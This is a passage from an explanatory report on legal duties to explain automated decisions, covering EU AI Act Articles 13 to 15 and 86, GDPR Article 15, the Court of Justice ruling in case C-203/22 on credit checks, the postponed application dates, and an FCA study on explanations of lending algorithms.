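This applicant falls furthest short on income when compared with people who barely qualified, but on job history when compared with all applicants. The commentary allows either method, so two lenders with the same model could lawfully list different reasons first.

The EU's AI Act covers many more uses. Its list of high-risk systems includes those that assess creditworthiness and those that triage emergency patients. Its main requirements, together with those of the EU's data protection law, are:

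| Provision | Confidence | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Instructions must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it | Users must be able to interpret the output; instructions must describe any built-in means of explaining it |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits and guard against relying on it too much | Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly and override it |
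| AI Act, Article 15 | Accuracy must be appropriate to the system's purpose | None |
| AI Act, Article 86 | None | People significantly affected by a decision can ask for the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| GDPR, Article 15 | None | People can ask for meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision |

None of these provisions expressly requires a system to give a calibrated confidence for each output. An overall accuracy figure could satisfy Article 13, but this kind of information did not help people in the experiment by Behzad and colleagues. A provider could still use confidence estimates for individual outputs to meet the duty in Article 14, as long as the provider tests whether overseers then reject more of the system's mistakes.

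Articles 13 to 15 were due to apply to the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone that date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. Article 86, which is in a different part of the Act, still applies from 2 August 2026. But the rules that define high-risk systems are among those postponed, so lawyers could dispute whether anyone can use Article 86 before December 2027.

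The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to automated credit checks. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract after such a check. The EU Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that had actually produced the result from her data, and that handing over a complex formula would not be enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

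The Court suggested that a company could explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. Attribution scores can't reliably show this (see the earlier section on testing them), but the company can find out by changing the data and running the model again. A lender could then report, for example, that it would have approved the same application if the applicant's income had been €3,000 higher.

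Giving people more detail than this may not help them. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority tested different explanations of lending algorithms. *Credit where credit is due* (FCA, 2025) reports that people who learned more about an algorithm's inner workings felt more confident judging its decisions but judged them less accurately on average.
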